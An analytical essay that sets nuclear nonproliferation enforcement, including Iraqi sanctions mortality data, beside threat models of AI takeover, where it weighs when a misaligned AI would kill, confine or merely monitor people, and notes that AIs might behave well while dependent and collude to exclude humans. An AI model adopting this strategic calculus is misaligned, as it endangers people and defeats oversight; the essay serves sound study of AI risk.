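Four days after Saddam Hussein's army invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the Security Council responded by banning nearly all trade with Iraq, apart from medicine and, in humanitarian cases, food. Coalition forces drove the Iraqi army out in early 1991, but the sanctions stayed. Under Resolution 687, adopted that April, the ban on Iraqi exports would end once Iraq had completed its disarmament, while the ban on most imports depended more loosely on the government's conduct. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that Washington did not accept that disarmament alone should end the sanctions, which gave Saddam Hussein less reason to cooperate.

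Iraq had imported about 70% of its food before the war, and bombing badly damaged its water, sewage and power systems. The government introduced rationing at once. In 1995 the Council approved a scheme to let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine, but talks with Baghdad dragged on, and larger supplies began to arrive only in 1998.

The best-known evidence of harm was a 1999 survey by UNICEF, carried out with the Iraqi government's cooperation. In the centre and south, which Saddam Hussein controlled, interviewers visited about 24,000 households and asked women about every child they had borne. The results put the death rate of children under five at 56 per thousand births in the late 1980s and 131 in the late 1990s. UNICEF's director said there would have been 500,000 fewer child deaths from 1991 to 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s. An independent panel reviewed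 the survey's methods and found no problem.

Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), two demographers at the London School of Economics, concluded in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* that the Iraqi government had rigged the survey results to get the sanctions lifted. The government had supplied the interviewers in the centre and south, so it could have interfered in the field or during data entry. Three large surveys after the invasion, in 2004, 2006 and 2011, also collected full birth histories. All three put child mortality for 1995 to 2000 at around 40 per thousand, with only a slight rise between 1990 and 1991. *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (Dyson 2009) had already drawn attention to the first two surveys.

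Parents might have forgotten or concealed deaths in the later surveys. The 2004 survey team suspected this and interviewed every household again, but the rate still came out low. For underreporting to explain the low rates, all three surveys would have had to miss most of the deaths, and by about the same amount. An earlier survey, done in Baghdad in 1995, had led to an estimate of 567,000 child deaths, but when interviewers went back with international supervisors, they could not confirm many of the deaths behind that estimate.

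The wrong figure influenced both sides of the argument over the invasion. Opponents used it to warn of a humanitarian disaster. Tony Blair, who had taken Britain into the invasion as prime minister, told an official inquiry in 2010 that child mortality had fallen from 130 per thousand to 40 because of Saddam Hussein's removal. But the rate was probably already about 40 before the invasion.

Blair said that the higher rate meant about 90,000 deaths of young children a year, which implies roughly 700,000 births. At 40 per thousand, there would still have been about 28,000 deaths a year, or 77 a day. GICJ, a Geneva campaign group, rejects the new finding in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*. It recalls that Iraqis held funerals for children almost daily, which would have been true at either rate.

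The later surveys are also consistent with a smaller effect. Child mortality fell in neighbouring countries while Iraq's barely moved. If Iraq's rate would have fallen steadily from 40 to 30 deaths per thousand births over ten years without sanctions, they caused an average of 5 extra deaths per thousand births, or 3,500 a year and 35,000 over the decade. The real number could be much lower, because Iraq had been falling behind its neighbours since the early 1980s, when it was at war with Iran. Dyson and Cetorelli consider sanctions a very small part of the disasters that Saddam Hussein brought on the country. Child mortality also doesn't measure the harm to adults who lost their savings, jobs or medical treatment.

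Nuclear nonproliferation accounts for only part of this harm. The Security Council first imposed the sanctions over Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, then kept them over chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

### Medicine in Iran and hunger in North Korea

American sanctions on Iran exempt medicine, but patients still faced shortages after Washington restored the sanctions in 2018. Banks and drug companies often refused to handle legal sales because they feared American penalties. Iran makes most of its own medicines but imports many ingredients and specialised products. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that the shortages affected patients including those with leukaemia, epilepsy and a rare disease that blisters the skin. In October 2018 the International Court of Justice had ordered the United States to remove obstacles to sales of medicine and food. The United States responded by ending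 the 1955 treaty on which Iran had based its case.

The Iranian government made some shortages worse. In 2012, during an earlier round of sanctions, the health minister, Marzieh Vahid-Dastjerdi, complained publicly that the government had not given her ministry the foreign currency it needed to import medicine. The president dismissed her. Nobody has precisely separated the Iranian government's share of the blame from that of the United States. The sanctions also concerned missiles and armed groups, not only Iran's nuclear program.

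*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, a cross-country comparison, estimates that sanctions damage health about as much as armed conflict does, with American and economic sanctions among the most harmful. Self-selection is a problem here too, because sanctioned governments are often already at war or running their economies badly.

The effects on North Koreans are harder to judge because outsiders can't collect data freely there. In 2016 and 2017 the Security Council banned the country's main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and limited its fuel imports. Aid agencies needed special permission to bring in almost anything made of metal, including medical equipment, and often waited months to get it. The campaign group Korea Peace Now estimated that delays and shortfalls in United Nations aid contributed to nearly 4,000 deaths in 2018, mostly of young children.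 That estimate holds only if the aid would otherwise have arrived and worked as planned.

North Korea's worst catastrophe, the famine of the mid-1990s, killed hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps more than a million, a decade before the first United Nations sanctions over the bomb. The causes were the loss of Soviet support, floods and a state farming system that the government would not reform. In 2020 Kim Jong Un closed the border against Covid-19, and trade with China fell by about 80% in a year. Between the famine and the border closure, sanctions probably did real damage to a population that its own government had already made very poor.

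### The countries that nobody punished

Iraq, Syria, Iran and North Korea are the only countries that joined the treaty without the bomb and later suffered bombing or United Nations sanctions over a nuclear programme. Together they have about 190 million people, roughly one in 25 of the people in the treaty's non-nuclear countries. The other non-nuclear members have mostly had to accept inspections, go without some technology and hold a lower status, which is a very light burden by comparison.

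If Coe and Vaynman's collusion theory is right, however, Mexicans and Finns benefit from the pressure that falls on Iranians, and their own light burden may depend on it.

The main benefit to set against these costs is the nuclear explosions that did not happen, which can be roughly estimated. Since 1945, no country has killed anyone with a nuclear explosion, either in war or by accidental detonation. Nuclear-armed states have kept arsenals for a combined total of about 500 years. If each arsenal had carried a 1% yearly risk of such a disaster, the chance of this record would have been less than 1%. The record is unlikely for any yearly risk above about 0.6%.

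Suppose the cap has kept six more countries from having the bomb for the 56 years since 1970, or 336 country-years. The table shows the expected number of deaths avoided at that maximum risk and at a lower one.

| Deaths in one disaster | Risk of 0.1% a year | Risk of 0.6% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (about one Hiroshima) | 34,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 million (a regional nuclear war) | 3.4 million | 20 million |

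If the most likely disaster were a single bomb on one city, the number of lives the cap could be expected to save would be about equal to the Iraqi civilian deaths since 2003, even at the highest plausible risk. If it were a nuclear war between two neighbours, the expected benefit would be far larger than all the harms of enforcement combined. The war scenario makes the stronger case for the cap, because a country that builds a bomb usually has an enemy in mind, but the estimate rests on guesses about an event that has never happened.

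Some scholars would dispute the sign of these numbers as well as their size. Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make war too dangerous to start, and that an Iranian bomb would make the Middle East more stable. His argument fits some victims of attack, since a nuclear-armed Iraq would probably not have been invaded in 2003. John Mueller, whom Fuhrmann quotes, thinks the spread of the bomb has had almost no consequences. If either is right, the cap has added much less safety than the table implies.

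The harm done by the invasion of Iraq shouldn't be attributed to the cap, even if the table is right. The invasion didn't prevent a bomb, because sanctions and inspections had already ended Iraq's nuclear weapons programme by the mid-1990s. Those measures did serious harm to Iraqis, but far less than UNICEF's survey suggested.

### Rulers and their subjects

According to Fuhrmann, every country without nuclear weapons whose nuclear programme has been attacked was undemocratic. That may help attackers justify the strikes, but it also means that the people who were bombed had little or no say in the nuclear policy that led to the attacks.

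Some rulers did suffer. The 2026 war killed at least 70 senior Iranian officials, according to Diario Libre. American troops captured Saddam Hussein, and an Iraqi court had him hanged in 2006 for the killing of villagers at Dujail, not for his weapons. The Iraq and Iran wars both killed far more civilians than rulers.

Sanctions have hurt rulers less than the people they govern. A government that controls rationing, imports and foreign currency can feed its supporters first, and Saddam Hussein's government got steadily better at evading the restrictions. After Iraq, the Security Council tried to correct this by freezing the assets of named people and companies and imposing travel bans. Its early sanctions on Iran mostly followed that pattern, as did its first sanctions on North Korea in 2006. The Council extended the North Korean sanctions to whole industries only after Kim Jong Un kept testing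 weapons. Kim remains in power and still has his warheads, while North Korean textile workers and fishermen have lost their export trade.

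## Would powerful AI systems cap human AI research and otherwise leave people alone?

AI systems powerful enough to decide what people may build would have a reason to limit human AI research, because people who had built one powerful AI could build another that might compete with the first.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He accepts that people alone might be no match for such a system, but thinks the next superintelligence they built could threaten it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, mentions this threat as a reason AIs might kill people on purpose.

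An incumbent's motive to cap newcomers is probably strongest while its lead is short. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did. An AI that had been improving itself for decades and controlled most of the world's computers would have much less to fear from a rival that people had just switched on.

Even an AI with a strong motive to limit human AI research could do so in different ways. It could impose a cap by monitoring laboratories and computers while letting people run everything else. It could also take over their governments or kill them.

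### Gatekeepers and nannies

The physicist Max Tegmark imagines something very like a cap in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). His "gatekeeper", as Conn (2017) summarises it in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, is a superintelligence that aims to prevent the creation of another while interfering as little as necessary. In this future, people have plenty of helper robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, and some people have merged with machines, but the limit on superintelligence has permanently stalled technological progress. Tegmark also describes a "zookeeper" AI that keeps some people alive in conditions they hate, and a future in which a human-run surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research.

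In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), AI researcher and entrepreneur Ben Goertzel proposes building an AI to guard humanity. He expects advancing technology to let small groups do more and more damage, and doubts that governments can keep up. The nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. Its goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its work, ending disease and scarcity, and avoiding actions that a strong majority of people would oppose. It would have to hand power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary.

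The nanny would do far more than cap one capability. Goertzel concedes that installing it would take either more cooperation than the great powers have ever managed or one group acting without anyone else's permission. He calls the idea odious but defends it the way people defend government, as better than the alternatives. He answers only "Oops" to the worry that someone might discover a fatal flaw after the nanny had taken charge.

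The 200-year limit is also less firm than it looks. Goertzel suggests that people might launch the nanny again if they still had no safe way to build a superintelligence when the time was up. In a later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he allows for a version that would hold off runaway machine intelligence forever. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also had a kind of expiry date, and when it came, the members made the treaty permanent.

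According to the wiki article *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a nanny AI safe would require solving most of the problems of making any superintelligence safe. If they are right, people who could build a trustworthy nanny AI would have little need for it.

The gatekeeper and the nanny both enforce a cap because people gave them that goal. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, would have to prefer a cap for its own reasons.

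### How little it might cost to leave people alone

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, replied to Soares in a comment under the post. He guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources by killing everyone. The main drawback of sparing people, for the AI, is delay. An AI expanding its industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year.

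A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Distant galaxies are moving out of reach as the universe expands, so an AI that starts later can collect less. If we assume for simplicity that the resources within reach shrink evenly to nothing over ten billion years, or 120 billion months, a month's delay loses one part in 120 billion, which is within Christiano's range.

When keeping people alive takes so few resources, even a very weak preference for doing so would be enough. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, being considerate to strangers and honouring gods they doubt exist. He can't think of a plausible kind of AI mind that we could be confident would be completely indifferent to the civilisation that made it.

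AI systems that left people alone would also have to keep them from building a rival. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, replied in the same discussion that even several superintelligent AI police for every person would use little energy compared with people's own bodies. They could also look after the people they were watching.

Shulman's point holds best for an AI that has already expanded into space. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts. Policing them with ten times as much power would take 8 terawatts. That is about one part in 50 trillion of the sun's output, but more than twice the world's present electricity generation. An AI that had only just taken over would find it very hard to supply that much power, at the time when it had most reason to fear a rival.

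### Why killing people might be easier

Soares argues against a cap in a footnote, asking "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" He thinks that killing people would be much easier than building a monitoring system good enough to catch them making another superintelligence, because they would be trying to defeat the monitoring.

The nuclear record partly supports him. Iraq hid a bomb programme from inspectors, and Khan's buyers got round export controls. But the IAEA has far fewer people and much weaker powers than the governments it watches, and its inspectors are no cleverer than the engineers they inspect. Goertzel compares the job of his proposed AI nanny to that of an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. If AI systems were that much more intelligent than people, the inspectors' failures in Iraq would be a poor guide to how well those systems could enforce a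 cap.

Soares mainly argues that an AI completely indifferent to people would kill them for their resources, even without the threat of rivals. It might burn the living world for fuel, or build collectors around the sun and leave Earth to freeze. It could mine Earth as well as the asteroids. A motive to prevent competition would give it another reason to kill people.

Soares is asking what an indifferent AI would do, while Christiano doubts that an AI would be indifferent, so their disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Soares replied that he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he expects it to satisfy that preference with an improved imitation, which he does not count as sparing us. He thinks making an AI care even slightly about actual people is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good goals.

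He also considered an outcome close to a cap, in which people survive but are confined to the solar system and held to a low level of technology forever. He gave it a low probability. Shulman answered that the AI could, at little loss to itself, spare people even those limits and let them have a small share of its resources.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research expects about half of the people then living to die if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, and puts the chance of human extinction in that case at about 25%. He counts as dead anyone whom the AIs alter beyond recognition without consent. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

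| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industry makes Earth unlivable | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| The AIs want people dead or drastically altered | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About a quarter of people die on average |

The last row assumes that industry has not already wiped everyone out. The three chances of extinction add up to roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, so the average share of people who die across all cases is about half.

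The estimate for industry depends mostly on whether the AIs care a little about people. Greenblatt agrees with Christiano that keeping people alive would take well under a billionth of the AIs' resources, and he thinks it about 85% likely that they would have at least a small motive to do it. They might value people for their own sake, or expect aliens they meet later to reward them for sparing humans. He also takes seriously the possibility that they would bargain with parties they can never contact, with each side acting on its prediction of what the other would do.

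A small motive to spare people may not be enough. An AI may be too impatient to accept a month's delay, or several AIs may be racing one another. An AI might also never get round to it, as human organisations often neglect things that would take few resources but are nobody's priority. Greenblatt puts the chance of such a failure at about 20%, or about 15% after allowing for the chance that the AIs care a good deal. That gives people about a 72% chance (0.85 × 0.85) of surviving the AIs' industrial expansion. He raises the figure to about 75% because some AIs may not want to expand quickly.

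A commenter on the Redwood Research post accepted this reasoning but put the chance that the AIs would care at all at no more than 10 to 15%. If that chance is 12% rather than 85%, people survive the industrial expansion in only about one case in ten. Nobody has evidence that could settle which number is closer. Under Soares's post, Greenblatt had earlier estimated a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people if they took over, and he later cut that to about 20%.

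People could also survive without being left alone. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a very weak motive might boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter. Scanning their brains and running them as software would take even fewer resources, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's total, compared with up to a billionth for preserving Earth. People in a shelter would have lost their territory and governments to a conquest. Greenblatt's expectation that half of humanity would survive therefore does not imply that half would live under a cap.

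### When a deal beats a war

An AI that people could still hurt badly would have another reason to leave them alone. Simon Goldstein studies this case in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* using the bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon described in 1995. In the model, two sides, A and B, divide a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p* and the war destroys a share *d* of the pot. A can therefore expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting, and B can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

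Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of everything. On average, the AI would end up with 72% of the original total and people with 8%. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives people between 8% and 28%. The width of that range always equals *d*, the share the war would destroy. (Goldstein's text gives the top of side A's range as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), where *p* is A's chance of winning. That is what side B expects from war, and the top of A's range should be 1 minus that amount.) A cap could be one of these deals, with people keeping their governments and some resources in exchange for not building a rival AI.

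Wars happen anyway, and Goldstein thinks the usual causes would be especially strong between AIs and people. One cause is disagreement about who would win. If the AI believes it has an 80% chance of winning, it will want at least 0.64 of the pot. If people believe the odds are even, they will want at least 0.40. Those demands add up to 1.04, so no division satisfies both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because people cannot easily measure an AI's military strength and have no earlier war to judge by, and because many assume machines will always obey.

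A deal can also fail because one side is growing stronger. Suppose people and AIs are evenly matched this year, but from next year the AIs would win 95% of the time. War would again destroy a fifth of each year's pot, and the winner would get the rest every year. If people fight now, they can expect 0.4 of a pot a year, or 4 over ten years. If they make peace, the AIs might give them the whole pot this year, but after that would need to offer only 0.04 a year, for a ten-year total of 1.36. People therefore do better to attack now. The AIs can make the same calculation and may strike first.

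A cap on human AI research would worsen this problem, because people who accepted it would be giving up their best chance of catching up. Goldstein makes a similar point about compromises over whether AIs may improve themselves and whether people may switch them off. Any such compromise would change the balance of power, so neither side could rely on the other to honour it later. He also doubts that the two sides could keep a war limited. Human enemies often respect distinctions that protect both sides, such as that between soldiers and civilians, but AIs may have no civilians. His remedies include having people limit the growth of AI capabilities, giving AIs property rights, and perhaps giving them a territory of their own, such as Antarctica.

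Goldstein is also the only one of these writers to use nuclear history in an argument about conflict between AIs and people. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on the Iraqi reactor as an attempt to stop a shift in power, and the practice of not using nuclear weapons as a limit that both sides in a war recognise. He does not use the nonproliferation treaty. Soares, Christiano, Shulman and Greenblatt cite no nuclear precedent, and Goertzel mentions only the Manhattan Project, as an example of what a determined effort can achieve. Scher and colleagues use nuclear controls, but as experience for governments that want to restrict AI research. The idea that AIs might treat people as the incumbents treated Mexico or South Korea therefore needs its own defence.

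Goldstein limits his model to AIs with roughly human-level power. He compares a conflict with a far stronger AI to people stepping on anthills. As *p* approaches 1 and *d* approaches 0, the range of possible deals and the share people can demand both shrink to nothing.

### Which term decides

A single inequality can cover both the weaker AIs and the far stronger ones. An AI prefers a cap to killing everyone when

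*M* + *R* < *E* + *V*

Each term is a share of everything the AI could otherwise get. *M* is what the AI uses to monitor people plus the resources it leaves to them. *R* is the remaining risk, the chance that people build a rival anyway multiplied by what the AI would lose if they did. *E* is what the AI would expect to lose by trying to eliminate people, including the risk of losing the war. *V* is the most the AI would give up to keep people alive and governing themselves, either because it cares about them or because it expects someone else to reward it.

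The table compares three AIs of increasing strength. The figures for the two weaker ones are invented. They assume that monitoring takes 5% of the AI's resources and that people have a 10% chance of building a rival that would take half of what the AI has. The last column uses the top of Christiano's range for the resources needed to spare people, and his claim that an advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources.

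| | Would probably win, at high cost | Would almost surely win, at low cost | Far stronger than people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning; share destroyed | 90%; 20% | 99%; 5% | Near 100%; near 0 |
| Resources left to people (in *M*) | 8% | 1% | 1 billionth |
| Monitoring (in *M*) | 5% | 5% | 1 trillionth |
| Remaining risk (*R*) | 5% | 5% | 1 billionth |
| Cost of elimination (*E*) | 28% | 6% | Near 0 |
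| *V* needed for a cap | None | 5% | 2 billionths |

The weakest AI prefers a cap even if it cares nothing for people, because it would lose 28% in a war and 18% under a cap. *E* is the deciding factor, much as fear of a war with Pakistan may have helped stop India from bombing Kahuta. But people know this AI will grow stronger, and they may not wait for that to happen.

The AI in the middle column is the most dangerous of the three. It can win easily, but it cannot yet easily monitor people or ignore what they might build. It would need to value people at 5% of everything it could get, which is fifty times the thousandth that Greenblatt calls a large motive. Greenblatt and Christiano both expect weaker AIs to kill more people while taking over, which fits this pattern. Christiano thinks such AIs might find it hard to make sure people were no threat without killing them.

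For the strongest AI, everything except *V* is tiny. If *V* is zero, the AI kills people, because killing them requires almost nothing and even an easy cap requires slightly more. If *V* is a thousandth, it is 500,000 times what a cap requires. Soares may be right that clever people would make monitoring much harder than Christiano thinks, but this AI would still choose a cap that required 100,000 times as much as in the table. His argument about evaders therefore matters mainly if the AI is nearly indifferent to people, and he expects such an AI to kill them for their resources anyway.

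*V* also has to include some value for human self-government. An AI that cared only about keeping people alive could put them in a shelter, where they could not build a rival, and save nearly all of the two billionths. That saving is tiny, but Christiano's and Greenblatt's hopes rest on a motive that is also tiny. A cap is likely only if the AI would forgo that saving to let people live freely on Earth, which is a more specific preference than not wanting them dead.

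The last column also assumes that the AI has no equals. Suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month and will eventually divide everything in proportion to their size. If one of them pauses for a month to keep Earth livable, it ends up with a third instead of a half. It loses a sixth of everything by sparing people, whereas an AI on its own would lose one part in 120 billion. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. The AIs could avoid the loss by agreeing to pause together, much as the superpowers in Coe and Vaynman's model found it worthwhile to hold newcomers back only if they colluded. But as another commenter under Soares's post pointed out, AIs that could reach such an agreement could also agree to divide up the universe without including people in the negotiations.

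## Where the nuclear case and the AI case differ

Many people who would never expect AIs to treat humanity as Washington treated South Korea have looked to the nuclear cap as a model for AI. They propose that governments restrict what people build. This is much closer to the nuclear case than AI systems restricting everyone, so their proposals are good for seeing which parts of the nuclear case apply to AI.

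### An IAEA for AI

OpenAI has held up the IAEA as a model since 2023, when its founders proposed an international authority for AI more intelligent than people, according to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model*. In July 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a forum led by the United States that would also learn from aviation and banking rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Chesterman and Hall (2026) replied in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that AI is too important to leave to a handful of companies or powerful states, and called for an international agency.

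Any such agency would need rules to enforce, as the IAEA has had since the NPT. On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Perplexity is also hard to inspect, because a company can measure it only after at least partly training a model.

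Scher and colleagues' draft treaty fills in most of these gaps. (An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already borrowed from the NPT.) The new draft would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. The United States and China would run the treaty through a council on which each had a veto.

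Unlike the NPT, this treaty would forbid the dangerous technology to everyone, including the two countries in charge. It would still have two tiers, because only those two would have vetoes at first, and non-members could not own the relevant chips. It also depends on the kind of superpower collusion that Coe and Vaynman describe. American and Chinese experts have discussed a narrower form of cooperation, against terrorists and others who might misuse AI, in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*.

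Scher and colleagues say that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, a standard the nuclear cap has never met. If governments evaded an AI ban at random, as often as countries have built the bomb since 1970 (one every 14 years), the chance of going 30 years without a failure would be *e*^(−30/14), or about 12%. Over 80 years, it would be about 0.3%. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that the nuclear method "has worked before" and that another 80 years might well be enough.

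Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reason to expect fewer failures than in the nuclear case. A bomb protects its owner, but they believe a superintelligence would kill its maker along with everyone else, so a government that agreed with them would not build one, whatever its neighbours did. They would accept military force as a last resort against a government that disagreed, and they cite the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. That precedent is discouraging because most of Iran's highly enriched uranium seems to have survived.

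The shared fear of suicide would help AI incumbents much less than it helps nuclear powers. People living under AI incumbents might see a rival AI as their best chance of regaining control, and some would take the risk.

### Software copies and shrinking thresholds

The nuclear cap was very expensive, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls it somewhat enforceable because every bomb needs material that is hard to get. Advanced AI chips are a similar bottleneck. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

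The comparison no longer holds once someone has trained a model. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file leaves the original in place. If weights were tracked the way the IAEA tracks nuclear material, the "material unaccounted for" would be zero after the theft. Companies also publish some weights for anyone to download.

Inspectors also can't see model weights stored on a private computer. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that an approach based on nuclear safeguards is no longer enough to stop terrorists who want help with weapons, because some AI models are now cheap enough to run locally.

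In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a nonproliferation policy against terrorists and deterrence for rival great powers. Under the nonproliferation policy, governments would track advanced chips, laboratories would guard their weights, and developers would build in safeguards against helping with attacks. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, objects that reaching any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming chip in a couple of years. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land would be under suspicion.

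Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train an AI of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. If the IAEA's 25 kg of uranium-235 shrank at that rate for ten years, it would be about 0.4 grams, roughly the amount in 20 tonnes of ordinary soil. To give a rough idea of the timing, the table applies the same rate to a training run at the limit of their proposed ban, on the 16 chips that anyone could own without inspection, running at full speed.

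| Years of further progress | Operations needed for the same ability | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1 day |

By the sixth year the run would also be far below the treaty's approval threshold. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better training methods, though they dislike restricting research. They think the ban is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. But progress can also come in jumps. The transformer design behind today's language models cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

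Toner's objection applies only to fixed levels of ability. The most capable systems of the day are much easier to watch because they still need enormous clusters. Her objection also does not cover the risk of AI takeover, and she accepts short delays that give society time to prepare its defences. She values the existing delay, in which developers keep their newest models private and openly available equivalents follow months or years later.

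AI incumbents might fear only AIs about as capable as themselves, or they might fear any AI above some fixed level, perhaps because it could improve itself in secret. In the first case, their own improvement would keep raising the computation a rival needed, and they could let people use ordinary computers unwatched. In the second, they would have to monitor smaller and smaller machines as software improved. That would raise two terms in the last section's inequality: *M*, the share of resources that goes to monitoring and to what people keep, and *R*, the remaining risk of a rival. Software therefore makes a mild cap less likely than it was with uranium. This is fairly certain for AIs with a short lead and doubtful for AIs that are far ahead.

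### Would AIs need people?

The nuclear powers needed other countries, and this sometimes led them to enforce the cap less strictly. The United States set aside its objections to Pakistan's bomb programme while it needed a base for the Afghan war. Early AI incumbents would also need people to run the power stations, mine the metals and repair the machines that make chips. An AI that killed them too soon might lose the power and chips it needs to run. This dependence raises *E*, what the AI would expect to lose by eliminating people, and so makes a cap more likely.

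The AI would probably stop needing people, though, once robots could do the work. An AI with no rivals could wait for that. If the resources within its reach shrink as slowly as assumed earlier, waiting ten years would lose it one part in a billion of them. It would also have good reason to treat people well in the meantime, whatever it planned to do later, so a decade of good behaviour would be weak evidence about its intentions.

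An AI that needed people might still conquer them. Many colonial governments conquered people to get their labour, and an AI that depended on chip factories might prefer to run the countries that had them.

The newcomers' dependence on the incumbents helped make conquest unnecessary. Washington could stop South Korea's weapons work by threatening to withdraw fuel and troops. If people came to rely on AIs to run hospitals, farms and power grids, AIs could enforce a cap without violence by withholding those services. AIs would also depend on people at first, so we can be fairly confident that the cap would tend to start out mild, but nobody knows how long AIs would go on needing people.

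### Leaving, hedging and changing patrons

Countries under the nuclear cap can still put pressure on the incumbents. They can leave the treaty, as North Korea did, or move closer to a bomb without building one. In October 2026 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the General Assembly of worrying reports that countries he did not name were talking about acquiring nuclear weapons, according to AP's *Nuclear power use could more than triple by 2060, says IAEA chief* (2026). Newcomers can also turn to a rival patron, as Iran has done with China.

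Governments that don't build advanced AI have some leverage over the companies that do, because the companies need customers. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union should admit to their markets only AI products that pass agreed safety tests. President Macron made a similar suggestion to a summit in Barbados, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. An AI that no longer needed to sell anything could ignore the threat of being shut out of these markets.

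People also couldn't leave a regime that covered the whole planet. They could hedge by keeping secret copies of models and a supply of trained researchers. But Iran's experience suggests that visible hedging invites attack once the incumbents stop believing that the hedger will stop short of building a weapon. An AI worried about rivals might attack a computer science department the way Israel bombed the reactor at al-Kibar.

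People would have the best chance of leverage if there were more than one AI incumbent. If two AIs distrusted each other, each might protect some people to keep them from helping the other, and people could play the AIs against each other, as nuclear newcomers once did with reactor suppliers. But rivalry would also make sparing people a greater disadvantage, since an AI that paused to keep Earth livable would fall behind the other. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

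A mild cap is less likely to stay mild in the AI case because people have little leverage. The incumbent AIs could choose the terms at the start and tighten them later. Most newcomers in the nuclear case also lost bargaining power after the treaty became permanent in 1995. People's weaker leverage is one of the more certain differences between the two cases, provided that the AIs are strong enough to rule.

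### Who would hold the incumbents back

Voters, courts and legislatures have placed some limits on the nuclear powers, but fewer than one might hope. Opposition in the Security Council over Iraq and the International Court of Justice's order over Iran both failed to restrain the United States.

Fear of losing soldiers in an occupation has probably been a stronger restraint. About 4,500 American troops died in Iraq, and American governments have since been reluctant to occupy another country of that size. When the United States attacked Iran in 2025 and 2026, it relied mainly on bombing and a blockade. AIs that fought with machines would have no soldiers' families to answer to, so this restraint would largely disappear.

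An AI might still hold back because its developers had trained it to. A government's policy can change when its leaders do, as when the United States abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Copies of one AI would share values, and if those included respect for human self-government, the AI might keep its word more reliably than any democracy has. But if the training went wrong, the AI would have no internal opposition, and voters could not replace it at the next election.

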